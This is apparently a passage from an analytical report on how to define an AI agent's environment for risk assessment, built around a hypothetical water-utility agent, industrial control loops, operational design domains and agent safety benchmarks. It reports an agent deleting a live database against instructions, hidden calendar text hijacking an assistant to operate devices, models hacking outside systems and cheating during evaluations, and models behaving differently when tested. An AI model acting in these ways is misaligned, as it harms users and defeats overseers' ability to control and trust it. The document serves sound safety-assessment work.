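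Their definition of mediation is less helpful about the quality of the human check. It requires a person's interpretation, decision-making "or action". An operator who copies each proposed dose into the control panel without reading it satisfies the last of these, and so the agent gets the same score as one whose proposals go to a careful chemist. The difference between the two operators is easy to state. If the agent makes p dangerous proposals a year and the operator stops a fraction d of them, the number of dangerous doses is

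p(1 − d).

With ten dangerous proposals a year, an operator who stops 90% of them lets one through, and an operator who stops 20% lets eight through. If an operator stops none of them (d = 0), human review provides no protection. A utility that claims the lower score should be able to give some evidence about d, for example by counting how many deliberately bad proposals its operators catch in a drill.

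The Commission's distinction between recommendations and decisions has much the same gap. The Commission refers to recommendations that people will evaluate, but it counts a proposal as a decision only when software applies it automatically. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) warns more directly against treating the availability of a takeover button as proof of effective control.

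### Live digital systems

A more basic problem with the three columns is that some agents don't fit any of them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that carries out transactions worth millions of dollars by itself. The first is plainly mediated, but the second does not fit any column. It is not in a simulation, because the money is real. It is not mediated, because no person has to interpret its outputs or act on them. It is not physical, because it does not handle tangible objects in a material space. An agent that edits a company's production database, the one its business runs on, does not fit for the same reasons.

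The presence of people in a market does not by itself make the trading agent human-mediated, because the people who bear a loss often could not have prevented it. For example, a pension saver who learns in March about a bad trade in January did not mediate that trade.

The records of real and simulated trades both sit on physical machines, so classifying a trading environment as physical for that reason would leave the simulated column empty.

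A more convincing approach is to classify the trading agent by the considerations behind the columns. The trade persists, the agent usually cannot reverse it without someone else's consent, and other people gain or lose money by it. For these reasons, the trading agent belongs with the physical agents, even though it touches nothing. This reading keeps the purpose of the scheme but drops the phrase "tangible objects".

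The trading agent's score depends on how the assessor classifies its environment. With intermediate impact, it gets E.4 if the assessor treats the environment as physical, E.3 if mediated, and E.2, the same score as ChatGPT-3.5, if the assessor assumes that digital environments are simulated. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own description of Claude with tools doesn't fit neatly into one category. They say it acts primarily through a mediated environment but can also shape the world more directly through API calls. The API calls seem to raise its score, but they have no column of their own.

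The scheme lacks a category for live digital systems, meaning software in real use whose changes have real consequences. The definition refers to use because the technology alone does not determine whether a system is live. For example, a utility may keep two identical copies of its maintenance database, one for testing and one for the crew. The agent may be unable to tell them apart, and a command that is harmless in the test copy would do harm in the crew's copy.

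Zhu and Cai come closest to supplying the category. Their review distinguishes copies of software, live digital services, simulated worlds, physical systems and shared social processes. They use the term "environmental coupling" for how directly an agent's actions affect each of these. Coupling ranges from states that people can reset, through live services with limits on them, to shared social and physical environments where effects are hard to reverse. They also point out that an environment's appearance is a poor guide to its coupling, since a vast generated landscape may run in a resettable simulator, while one short API call may affect a live bank or hospital.

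The scheme also treats human involvement differently. Delegated authority is a separate dimension that runs from recommendation, through reversible action under approval, to direct changes. The water agent's operator then counts mainly as a limit on what the agent may do alone, which is more natural than treating the operator as a type of environment. Delegated authority is not fully separate from coupling, because coupling also covers how directly the agent acts, and an operator makes its action less direct. Another dimension, temporal persistence, covers whether the agent's goals, memory and credentials outlast a single task.

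On this scheme the water agent has several profiles. It has authority only to recommend a dose, but it can directly change the maintenance records and place orders, both of which are live services. An assessor who relies on the "mediated" label may look only at the dose and miss the record changes and orders, which nobody checks. Zhu and Cai do not combine their dimensions into a score, and they offer their general approach as a heuristic, so an assessor cannot use it to rank a trading agent against a robot. This is a drawback for a regulator with a thousand systems to sort, but probably not for a utility with only one.

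Reversibility varies widely among live systems, so even a new column would need subdividing. Backups can repair less damage the longer people act on the changed data. If the water agent deletes a maintenance record, the utility may be able to restore it from a backup within minutes. But if the agent marks a pump as inspected and the crew skips it, restoring the old record a month later does not undo a month of wear.

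AI agents have destroyed live data. According to the America First Policy Institute, a US think tank, an agent belonging to the software company Replit deleted an entire live production database in July 2025, although the user had explicitly told it not to. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition that works on AI policy, counts two occasions in 2025 on which agentic tools wiped entire databases. These brief mentions in policy documents cannot show how often such losses happen, but they do show that an agent confined to software is not necessarily in a sandbox. The Replit case also shows that telling an agent not to do something does not remove its permission to do it.

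Tests in copied systems may not reveal this kind of failure. Zhu and Cai note that benchmark studies tend to miss the effects of live permissions and changing interfaces, and that much of the evidence on verification and recovery comes from settings that researchers can reset. If an agent deletes a database there, it loses a point and the experimenter can restore the database in a few seconds.

### From hidden text to household devices

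An agent can also move from a digital environment to a physical one during a task. In *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair hid instructions in calendar invitations. When a user asked Google's Gemini assistant about upcoming events, the assistant read the hidden instructions, and the researchers could make it operate home devices, including lights and window shutters.

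The calendar is a digital environment and the shutters are physical, so a two-part division has to place this assistant in both categories. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme handles this case better. It classifies the assistant as physical because the assistant moves tangible objects without a person in between, and places it at E.3 if its impact is constrained. Without a connection to the devices, the same model would be classified as mediated. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that an agent's profile changes with its tools, and such changes may become easier to make. Zhu and Cai describe an August 2026 preview from Anthropic of a common software layer through which agents could find and operate many kinds of programmable device. A household or a utility could then move an agent into the physical category by connecting a device, without anyone reassessing the agent.

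The E.3 score would still leave out the person who sent the invitation. The matrix grades what an agent can do to its environment, but the environment also includes whatever can affect the agent. The sender had no account on the assistant and no access to the house, and only needed to put text where the assistant would read it. The water agent could be affected in the same way, because it reads order confirmations from its chemical suppliers. An assessor could correctly list everything the agent can change and still overlook a supplier's email that alters the next dosing proposal.

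## Industrial control systems as part of the environment

When the utility's operator accepts one of the water agent's dosing proposals, the number goes into an industrial control system, which consists of the sensors, computers and machinery that run a physical process. Power stations, refineries and dams also depend on these systems. They are hard to classify as either digital or physical environments, because an agent acts on them by sending a message and the result is a physical change, such as a new pressure, temperature or dose.

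### From a reading to a dose

Suppose the works should keep 1.0 milligram of chlorine in each litre of water. This target is the set-point. A sensor in the pipe measures the chlorine and sends a reading of, say, 0.8. A controller, usually a rugged computer called a programmable logic controller (PLC), compares the reading with the set-point and speeds up the dosing pump. The pump is the actuator, the device that acts on the process. A little later the sensor sends a new reading and the controller adjusts the pump again. If x* is the set-point, m the reading and u the pump speed, a simple version of the controller's rule is

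new u = u + k(x* − m),

where k is a positive number that determines how strongly the controller reacts. The pump speed stops changing only when the reading equals the set-point.

The operator watches the readings on a screen and can change the set-point from there. A well-designed plant also has a safety system with its own sensor and its own way of stopping the pump. If the chlorine level exceeds a fixed limit, the safety system shuts off the dosing, whatever the controller is doing. Engineers keep the safety system separate from the controller so that one fault cannot disable both.

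The pump speed and the chlorine level in the water depend on each other, so neither the digital part nor the physical part of this loop alone explains what happens to the water. An assessor who goes by the agent's immediate action would still call changing the set-point from 1.0 to 3.0 digital, because it is the same sort of action as changing a cell in a spreadsheet.

Engineers divide up a plant differently, using the Purdue Model to sort its equipment into levels by distance from the physical process. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) uses the model to show where plants use AI or could use it. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, wrote the guidance with other agencies from the US and six more countries. The guidance uses "operational technology" to mean the equipment and software that control physical processes.

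| Level | Contents | Example at the water works | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Chlorine sensor, dosing pump | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | Local controllers | PLC | Small models that detect anomalies or maintain a safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Operator's screen | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3 | Supervision of the site | Archive of past readings | Predicting maintenance, advising operators |
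| 4 and 5 | Office and business networks | Maintenance records, chemical orders | Agents and language models that improve business processes |

CISA places language models mainly at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. The water agent fits this description. It edits records and places orders on the office network, and its dosing proposals reach the pump through the operator's screen. Because the levels describe where a system runs, an assessor who limited the agent's environment to level 4 would leave out the pump.

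### Control, code and the office network

A control system can be part of an agent's environment because the agent runs the industrial process, writes the controller's code, or works on an office network connected to the plant.

Data-centre cooling is an early example of AI running a process. In 2016, a system from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind recommended cooling settings for people to apply. A version announced in 2018 read the sensors every five minutes and sent settings to the local control system, which checked them before carrying them out. In 2022, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR reported that a learning system had controlled a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. None of these systems was a language model. The water utility would make the same change as Google, from recommending to acting, if it let its agent set the dose.

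Agents that write controller code are mostly language models. Agents4PLC (Liu et al., 2024) uses several language-model agents to turn a written requirement into code for a programmable logic controller (PLC) and check the code against a formal specification. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) presents a "plant-aware" agent for the same kind of programming. Such an agent may never communicate with the running process, and it may finish its work months before the code controls a pump. A time horizon that covers only the period when the agent is running would then exclude all of the code's physical effects.

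Formal checks are a safeguard here, but they cover only what somebody has specified. A check may prove that the program stops the pump whenever the reading exceeds 2.0, but it doesn't prove that the reading is right. If the specification leaves out the overflow tank, the proof doesn't cover the tank either. Whoever writes the specification therefore also decides how much of the plant belongs to the code-writing agent's environment.

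An agent on the office network may have no tools for the plant, but it can still affect the plant through the advice it gives. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri et al., 2026), a review of 226 sources on advanced AI in critical infrastructure, gives an example from an electricity grid. The grid operator uses an AI assistant to sort incidents, plan maintenance and support decisions. An attacker tampers with a document the assistant consults, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but plausible. A tired human operator, short of time, accepts the recommendation because it looks consistent with procedure. The action may then strain neighbouring systems, while other software reuses the same wrong information and delays the response.

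This hypothetical example shows a problem with relying on a network diagram to decide whether an office agent can affect the plant. The assistant never sends a message to a controller, but its advice affects the plant through a person who is authorized to operate the switches.

### How a false reading causes damage

He and colleagues warn that falsified temperature and pressure readings could lead to ecological damage and deaths. They do not test this claim and they omit most of the intermediate steps, but those steps can be inferred from how a control loop works.

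Suppose the chlorine sensor reports a value that is too low by an amount b. If x is the true concentration, the reading is m = x − b. The controller keeps adjusting the pump until m equals the set-point x*, so the true concentration settles at

x = x* + b.

With a set-point of 1.0 milligrams per litre and an error of 0.5, the water ends up at 1.5 while the operator's screen shows a normal 1.0. The controller and the pump are both working as designed.

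Errors in temperature and pressure readings have the same effect. A furnace whose sensor reads 50 degrees too low will settle 50 degrees too hot, which can wear out its lining or ruin what is inside it. If the sensor on a pressurised tank reads too low, the true pressure may rise until a relief valve opens and releases the contents, which can pollute the air or a river.

The effect of a false reading depends on where it enters the system. If it reaches the controller, the process changes without any human action. If it appears only on the operator's screen, the process stays as it was until the operator reacts. The safety system can limit the damage in both cases, but only if it has its own sensor. If it shares the controller's sensor, it also receives the reading of 1.0 and does not act.

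He et al. describe malicious agents, but the pathway requires neither malice nor the ability to change sensor data. The water agent cannot alter the sensor data, but it can record a calibration that nobody carried out. The sensor then drifts, b grows, and the equation above applies as it would after an attack. If the same false entry also covered the safety system's sensor, the utility could lose both defences.

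### Official guidance and bounded deployment

CISA and its partners advise operators to limit AI's direct control of a plant unless a person is in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices and because AI may be too slow for processes with strict timing. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. When an AI system fails, the plant should be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation.

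The guidance favors network designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system without giving it standing access to the plant. It also recommends training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as a second sensor or their own senses. This advice is especially useful for catching false readings. In the example, the operator's screen does not show the extra 0.5 milligrams, but a hand-held test of the water would.

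The guidance acknowledges a weakness in its main safeguard, the person in the loop. Staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need to run the plant without it, and they may miss whatever the AI misses. The operator may therefore be less effective after five years than on the first day, so an assessor who credits the operator with stopping most bad doses should periodically remeasure how often that happens.

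CISA's guidance considers a narrower range of harms in some places than in others. Its table of risks includes cascading failures and physical safety, but it explains safety in terms of systems that can harm "people or property". This leaves out the natural environment, even though dams and wastewater treatment are among its examples. The guidance also contains a fictional assessment of an AI system that predicts failures in an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The only stated risk is that the company might replace equipment too early, and the stakeholders are the operations team, the repair crew and the equipment's owners. The assessment leaves out failures that the system does not predict and the customers who would lose power. The example is short, but a utility that copied it would mostly be assessing the risk to its own maintenance budget.

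Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment", which means deliberately limiting an AI system's authority, its connections and its "consequence radius", or how far the harm from a failure can spread. Methods include narrow permissions, isolation from other systems, human approval and ways to undo changes. They think this should be the default for actions in critical infrastructure that are high-risk, safety-critical or irreversible. Limiting an agent's reach in this way should also make it easier to determine how far that reach extends, which is the focus of most discussions of scope.

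The water agent's permissions already limit it in several of these ways, but two of the recommended limits are weaker than they look. Human approval did not prevent the accident in Thapa and colleagues' own electricity example, because the operator approved the unsafe action. Undoing a change restores the set-point but does not affect water that has already left the works.

Thapa and colleagues partly answer the first point by insisting that organisations must design and practise human control, and cannot assume they have it because an override exists. They answer the second by measuring the time from the start of unsafe behaviour until somebody has contained it. If the works sends out 100 cubic metres an hour and containment takes three hours, it releases 300 cubic metres of badly treated water. An alarm that sounds within a minute makes little difference if getting permission to stop the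 pumps takes the rest of the three hours.

Of the 226 sources in their review, 157 address the new abilities that AI gives to attackers and defenders, and only 23 address how failures spread from one system to another (a source can count under both). They acknowledge that evidence on how failures spread is sparse. This makes it harder to set the outer limit of an agent's environment, which depends largely on that spread.

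### Tests and incidents

Some of the best public evidence about agents and control systems comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI builds simulated networks and measures how far a model can get in attacking them without human help. One of these, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

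Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate. A standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and an earlier version of Mythos both got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the simulation, before they reached the control system. Their attempts therefore did not test the plant's own controls, and AISI warned that the earlier Mythos failure did not necessarily mean the model was weak at attacking operational technology.

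The scores may overstate the danger to a real plant. The simulated networks are small, and the model starts with access to them. AISI notes that they lack active defenders, defensive software and any penalty for setting off alerts. AISI also reported in July 2026 finding cheating behaviour in all its evaluations of cyber capability, which makes any single score harder to interpret. But developers have released stronger models since May, so a score of 3 out of 10 probably understates what the best models can now do in the same simulation.

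Other tests have shown that an agent can reach systems outside the environment its testers gave it. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that models from both companies tried to compromise outside systems during cybersecurity tests and sometimes succeeded.

Human attackers have been reaching real control systems. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes a group that has targeted controllers in American water systems and in energy and government facilities since at least March 2026. US agencies believe the group is affiliated with Iran. The controllers were exposed and accepted the connection, so the attackers did not need a software flaw. They copied project files and manipulated the data on operators' displays, so part of the pathway that He and colleagues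 describe has already occurred. Separately, pro-Russian hackers tried and failed to disable a thermal power plant in western Sweden in spring 2025. The SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, notes that the Swedish government disclosed the attempt only in April 2026.

Neither account attributes the attack to an AI agent. The American case shows that some controllers are open to anyone who can connect to them, and AISI's tests show that a model can sometimes get through a simulated network to a control system. It is a fairly small step to infer from these findings that an AI agent could attack a real controller, but neither shows this directly.

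### Whether every networked agent can reach a control system

An agent with internet access can send messages to any device that will accept them, including some industrial controllers. One could therefore conclude that every such agent can reach industrial control systems, even an assistant that only manages a calendar.

Plant engineers can reasonably reply that many plants separate the control network from the office network, and that some allow data to flow only outwards. Even an agent that reaches the control network may achieve nothing. *PLCBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents can turn access to a PLC into a lasting physical effect, points out that a valid command may change something irrelevant to the process, be too weak to last, or be overwritten by the control program. In the chlorine loop, for example, the controller recalculates the pump speed every cycle, so a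 single false value would soon be replaced.

Causing serious damage also takes knowledge of the particular plant. Thapa and colleagues think that AI makes it easier for attackers to move from office systems to industrial ones but does not remove the need for this knowledge. That need may be becoming a weaker protection, however. According to Help Net Security, the security company Kaspersky believes that industrial firms are entering their technical problems into public AI models, and that attackers will eventually benefit from the knowledge that accumulates there.

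Hardware sets limits that no message can change. If the dosing pump can deliver at most 250 grams of chlorine an hour into a flow of 100 cubic metres an hour, it cannot add more than 2.5 milligrams per litre. But when the flow drops to 25 cubic metres an hour at night, the same pump can add 10 milligrams per litre. The limit also does not prevent the pump from delivering too little chlorine, which could let bacteria through to customers.

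Separation and hardware limits are reasons to change the numbers in a risk assessment, and only rarely reasons to shorten its list of scenarios. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, separation lowers a scenario's likelihood and a small pump reduces its consequences. Suppose an agent misbehaves in a relevant way f₀ times a year. Let p₁ be the probability that its action then gets through to the control network, p₂ the probability that it has a lasting effect if it does, and p₃ the probability that the safety system fails to stop that effect. The yearly frequency of harm is

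f = f₀ × p₁ × p₂ × p₃.

With invented values of 1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, this comes to 0.001, or once in a thousand years. Each probability has to account for what has already gone wrong. If the agent has also marked an overdue inspection of the safety system as complete, p₃ could be close to 1, which would raise the frequency to about 0.02, or once in fifty years. An analyst who took p₃ from the safety system's ordinary record would miss this increase.

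Network separation also blocks only network messages. An engineer's laptop can carry controller code into the plant, an operator can type in the dose that the water agent proposes, and the chemicals that the agent orders arrive by lorry. The pump and the water are therefore part of the agent's environment under any definition that includes effects through people, even if no cable connects the office to the plant.

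The calendar assistant has no such ordinary route to a plant. If its reach includes everything it could conceivably change, the engineers' reply does not justify excluding control systems altogether, but the assessor learns little by including them, because they would fall within the reach of every other agent on the internet too. A firm that uses one such assistant can sensibly leave control systems out. If the chance that any one assistant causes harm through a control system is one in ten million a year, the firm can ignore it, but a developer with ten million assistants in use should expect about one such case a year.

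## The environment as a set of permitted operating conditions

An AI agent's environment can be defined as the conditions in which it is permitted to operate. Engineers who certify vehicles take this approach. They write down the conditions in which a machine should work, assess it for those conditions and don't approve it for any others, rather than tracing everything it could affect. Similarly, a firm can leave control systems out when it assesses a calendar assistant, partly because nobody intends the assistant to run one.

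### Operating conditions for cars and other AI systems

An operational design domain is the list of conditions under which a system is permitted to operate. The term comes from self-driving vehicles, where typical conditions are the type of road and the weather. A car that drives safely on a highway on a clear day may be dangerous in a city or in heavy rain, so a finding that the car is safe means little without the list of conditions it applies to.

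Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed extending the idea to AI systems in general. Khlaaf complained that most AI audits examined a system's general properties without saying where people would use it. For general models such as GPT-3, this made risk impossible to evaluate in practice, because they had so many applications, each with its own risks.

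Khlaaf describes a system's domain under five headings: the application, the people involved, how a hazard arises (for example, through a sensor or the training data), protected characteristics such as race or disability, and the organisation's assets. Assessors work through the combinations and record each hazard they find, with its trigger and possible effects. In a sample entry for software that classifies skin cancers, the application is human health, the hazard arises through the training data, the characteristic is race, and the effect is a higher risk of missing cancers on skin that isn't white. Khlaaf also wants assessors to specify the role of any human in the loop, such as "warm body", from a list of nine.

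These headings mix conditions of use with parts of the system and with the people who may suffer harm. They are useful for finding hazards, but they are a poor test of whether a system is inside its domain at a given moment, because a system can't check a heading such as "training data" the way a car can check whether it is raining.

None of the five headings names the natural environment either, although Khlaaf defines safety as preventing a system from harming its surroundings, including the natural environment, and the severity scale counts significant, irreversible damage to it as catastrophic. An assessor at the water utility could work through all five headings without being prompted to consider the river, and the severity scale only rates hazards that are already on the list.

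### What the list of conditions limits

The water agent's domain might require river water no cloudier than a stated limit, a flow of 50 to 120 cubic metres an hour through the works, a chlorine sensor calibrated in the past month, and a trained operator on shift. At the night-time flow of 25 cubic metres an hour, the pump can add four times as much chlorine to each litre as it can by day. That flow would then be outside the domain, and the utility should find this out before the agent first runs at night.

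The list limits what the utility claims about the agent, but it can't keep the river clear. Suppose the water is within the limit on 360 days a year and too cloudy on the other five, after storms. On an ordinary day the agent's proposals lead to a bad dose with probability 0.001, and on a storm day with probability 0.2. The expected number of bad doses a year is

360 × 0.001 + 5 × 0.2 = 0.36 + 1 = 1.36.

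Nearly three-quarters of the bad doses come on the five storm days, so an assessment that covered only the permitted conditions would miss them and report 0.36. If the agent recognised four of the five storm days and handed the dosing to an operator who made no mistakes, the total would fall to 0.36 + 0.2 = 0.56. Most of the benefit of having a domain therefore depends on whether the agent recognises when conditions fall outside it and how well the handover works.

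The list doesn't limit the consequences either. Khlaaf insists that a system can do harm by meeting its specification. An agent that kept the chlorine at 1.0 milligram per litre in every permitted condition would meet its specification, but the treated water could still kill fish if the utility flushed its pipes into a stream. An operational design domain describes the circumstances in which the agent acts, so an assessor who uses it to define the environment will leave out the places the agent's effects reach.

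### Financial agents and the duty to stop

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, turn the operating conditions into part of a claim that a bank can test. Hsu once led, as acting head, the US agency that supervises national banks. The claim is that one particular deployed agent works reliably within a stated boundary:

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

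Here D is the deployment, T is how much the agent does on its own, O is the operational design domain, A⁺ and A⁻ are the kinds of action it may and may not take, and C is the set of controls around it. The domain covers the use case, the data, the customers, the jurisdiction and the consequences of failure. Hsu and colleagues list 52 candidate use cases in nine business lines, from retail banking to insurance, and expect the list to grow.

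They also require the agent to recognise when a request, an observation or the state of a system falls outside its assessed domain, and then to halt, refuse or refer the matter to a person, as its profile specifies. For example, a market research agent should refuse to handle margin calls, which are demands that an investor put up more money or securities. If the agent carries on regardless, the claim of reliability no longer holds.

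One worked example is an agent that sorts alerts about possible money laundering. Its domain includes two patterns in retail accounts: payments split up to avoid attention and money that moves on unusually fast. It excludes sanctions evasion, terrorist financing and laundering through trade. The claim lasts for a month, or until somebody materially changes the model, the tools, the patterns covered or the controls.

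Halting is a reasonable response for this agent because a person can take over the alerts. A water utility can't stop adding chlorine while it waits for a manager, because bacteria might reach customers. Hsu and colleagues partly allow for such cases by requiring a safe state, defined and tested by the institution, where no person approves the agent's actions as they happen. For the utility, that would probably mean returning to conventional control at a fixed set-point, and somebody would have to check that the set-point is suitable for storm water.

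Their treatment of human approval is better than most. If the logs show that a reviewer accepts everything by reflex, they count the deployment as more autonomous than its configuration suggests. They recommend testing reviewers with harmless but materially wrong proposals, which the software intercepts before they take effect. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale does not adjust for reflexive approval.

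The list of actions transfers less well from banks to waterworks. It has twelve classes, ordered largely by how hard an action is to undo, from reading data to creating further agents. The water agent's dosing proposal would be a recommendation, which the list describes as "fully reversible", and its edits to the maintenance records would be internal writes, which are "reversible". These descriptions fit the text on the screen, but not water that has left the works or a pump that has run for a month without inspection. Hsu and colleagues say the approach could apply outside finance if experts in each field worked out the details, which would include how reversible each action is.

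### Three accounts of deployment

An operational design domain indicates the conditions in which the evidence about an agent applies, but not how much is at stake in them. Recent accounts of deployment handle the stakes in different ways.

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025), a white paper for organisations that adopt agents, classifies an agent by its function, role, predictability, autonomy, authority, use case and environment. Environments range from simple to complex. In a simple environment, the agent has complete information, outcomes are predictable, the number of states or actions is finite, and no other actors matter. In a complex one, information is incomplete or noisy, conditions change, and other agents affect the results. The Forum recommends stronger safeguards as autonomy, authority and complexity increase.

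In their work on people losing control of AI systems, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examine three things outside the system. Its deployment context is its use case and the specific setting. Its affordances are the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, such as internet access. Its permissions are what it is allowed to do with those affordances. For instance, an agent might be able to read a social media site but not have permission to post there.

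The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a deployment environment as the use case and the "technical and institutional context" in which the system operates. It highlights the criticality of the systems and processes the AI interacts with, the AI's access to channels through which it can affect the world, and its permissions. Access is close to what Stix and colleagues call affordances, so the two accounts differ mainly in their criteria for judging a deployment dangerous.

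On the Forum's scale, the water agent's environment is fairly complex. The sensors are noisy, the river changes with the weather, the dose can take any value in a range, and the operator and suppliers make their own decisions. The agent can edit records and place orders by itself, but its authority is modest because it can only propose a dose. The Forum's approach would therefore suggest intermediate safeguards.

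Complexity mostly measures how hard the agent's job is, not how bad a mistake would be. An agent that opens and closes a single dam gate on a fixed timetable may have a simpler environment than one that plays poker against strangers for no money, even though its mistakes could do more harm. In the Forum's process, the organisation estimates the likelihood and severity of each harm at a later stage. The complexity scale is also imprecise. The white paper rates a robot vacuum cleaner's environment as moderate, while Larsen (2025), in *How to build a strong foundation for AI agent evaluation and governance*, an article for the Forum about the same white paper, calls it relatively simple.

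Stix and colleagues would first look at the setting and the use together. In their example, a military AI system that helps select targets is a high-stakes deployment, but one that only scans and transcribes archive documents is not. They count critical infrastructure as a high-stakes setting and note that an EU cybersecurity directive lists both drinking water and waste water as highly critical. Dosing is therefore a high-stakes use. The maintenance records are less clear, because a utility could argue that handling them is like transcribing archive documents.

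The argument would be weak, as another step in their method shows. They recommend considering every action that an affordance makes possible and its bad consequences. With access to the records, the agent can mark an inspection as complete, and the crew may then skip the pump. To prevent this, the utility could let the agent add notes but not close inspections.

The same conclusion follows more directly from the Safety Report's criteria. Criticality depends on the systems and processes the agent interacts with, so pump maintenance counts as critical no matter how clerical the agent's part is. The operator's screen would also count as access, since the Safety Report includes conversations with people as one way an AI system can affect the world.

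The differences are easier to see if the agent's circumstances change one at a time.

| Change | World Economic Forum | Stix and colleagues | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A storm clouds the river and upsets the sensor | More complex environment | Little change | Little change |
| The utility lets the agent set the dose | More authority | Wider permissions | Wider permissions |
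| The utility gives the agent a web browser | More authority, more complex environment | More affordances | More access |
| The agent moves to a decorative fountain | New use case, similar complexity | Probably no longer high-stakes | Lower criticality |

The Forum's scale measures complexity, so it reflects the storm but not the lower stakes of a mistake at the fountain. The other two accounts reflect those lower stakes but not the storm, because they measure criticality. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, complexity mainly affects how likely a scenario is, and criticality mainly affects its consequences. An assessor needs both, so it makes sense to combine the accounts.

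Stix and colleagues exclude what they call deviations, which are harmful events that people can contain easily and cheaply. They give the example of an AI system deleting an entire database. One day of bad dosing that the utility quickly corrected would probably also count as a deviation. Although the deployment would be high-stakes, its most likely accident would be too small for their analysis. They consider it important to limit such events, but a utility would need another method for them.

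All three accounts describe the place where the agent acts, and the river below the works is outside it. Stix and colleagues come closest to including the river, because they recommend looking for failures that cascade through connected systems even when the deployment is not high-stakes. They leave the assessor to decide whether a river counts as a connected system.

### Benchmarks as stand-ins for the real environment

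Much of the evidence that an agent is safe comes from a test environment that stands in for the real one. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 benchmarks, or standard sets of tests, published between April 2023 and March 2026. It classed 34 as sandboxed, meaning the agent uses tools in an isolated setting. Four run real tools inside software containers, one uses a language model to imitate the tools' replies, and one uses live systems. In 26 of the 40, the agent has a fixed and limited set of tools.

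Li and colleagues sorted the benchmarks into ten categories by the risks they mainly test. Nine benchmarks mainly test risks from several agents interacting, and seven mainly test risks to an agent's memory. None mainly tests robustness, a category that includes acting on invented information, errors that grow over several steps, and behaving safely when a request takes one form but not another. Seven benchmarks touch on robustness as a secondary subject.

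The category of "environment and ecosystem risks" has three benchmarks. "Ecosystem" here refers largely to tools, plug-ins and online services. The category includes irreversible physical and financial damage, but all three benchmarks test agents in simulated households. The largest has 1,350 tasks, so what is missing is a wider range of settings rather than more tasks. None of the three would reveal much about agents in a water works. AISI runs simulated attacks on control systems, but these instead measure whether a model can break in.

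Li and colleagues also ran twelve models on four benchmarks and compared the resulting safety rankings. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when there is no agreement at all. For m rankings of n models without ties,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)),

where S measures how far the models' total ranks differ from the average total. If one benchmark's safest model is also the safest on the others, its total is very low, and S is large. The result was W = 0.10. Four random rankings would give 0.25 on average, so the benchmarks agreed no better than chance.

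Some of this disagreement is harmless. One benchmark tests whether a model carries out harmful requests, two (AgentDojo and InjecAgent) test whether it obeys malicious instructions hidden in its data, and one tests whether it breaks rules under pressure to meet a target. A model could easily be good at one and bad at another. Grok 4.20 had the worst score on harmful requests (0.74, where lower is safer) but the best on AgentDojo (0.40). InjecAgent contributed almost nothing to the ranking because ten of the eleven models with complete results scored zero on it.

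The more worrying disagreement is between AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two tests of the same risk. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.00 on AgentDojo, the worst possible result, and 0.00 on InjecAgent, the best. Li and colleagues attribute the AgentDojo scores to highly capable models following all instructions, including hidden ones. This can't be the whole explanation, since the same models followed none of the hidden instructions in InjecAgent. A utility that had seen only one of these results would have misjudged how far that result could generalise.

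### What a sandbox cannot show

A sandbox is a good place to discover that an agent will do something dangerous, because no real harm results, but it provides much weaker evidence that the agent won't. Even a perfect score on a small sample is compatible with a meaningful failure rate. For the models that resisted all 50 of InjecAgent's attacks, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate extends to 7%. If the water agent had passed 50 tests and its true failure rate were 7%, ten proposals a day would produce about five bad ones a week, assuming that conditions at the waterworks resemble those in the test.

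Li and colleagues argue that less realistic tests tend to understate unsafe behaviour, reporting that more realistic benchmarks find higher rates of it. OpenAgentSafety, which uses real tools in containers, found unsafe behaviour in 50% to 86% of its safety-vulnerable tasks even when the user's request was harmless. ToolEmu, which imitates the tools, found failures 23.9% of the time. The comparison is suggestive, but the two benchmarks set different tasks, and the ToolEmu figure is for the safest agent it tested. Running the same agents on the same tasks at several levels of realism would provide better evidence.

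A plausible reason for the pattern, however, is that an agent may appear safe in a test because it is too incompetent to finish the harmful action. As models improve, the incompetence disappears, and an old test result becomes misleading even though nobody has changed the agent's instructions or tools.

Some models can tell a test from real use and behave differently in each, as AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) notes. A more realistic sandbox should help, but a model that notices small differences may still behave better in the test than in real use.

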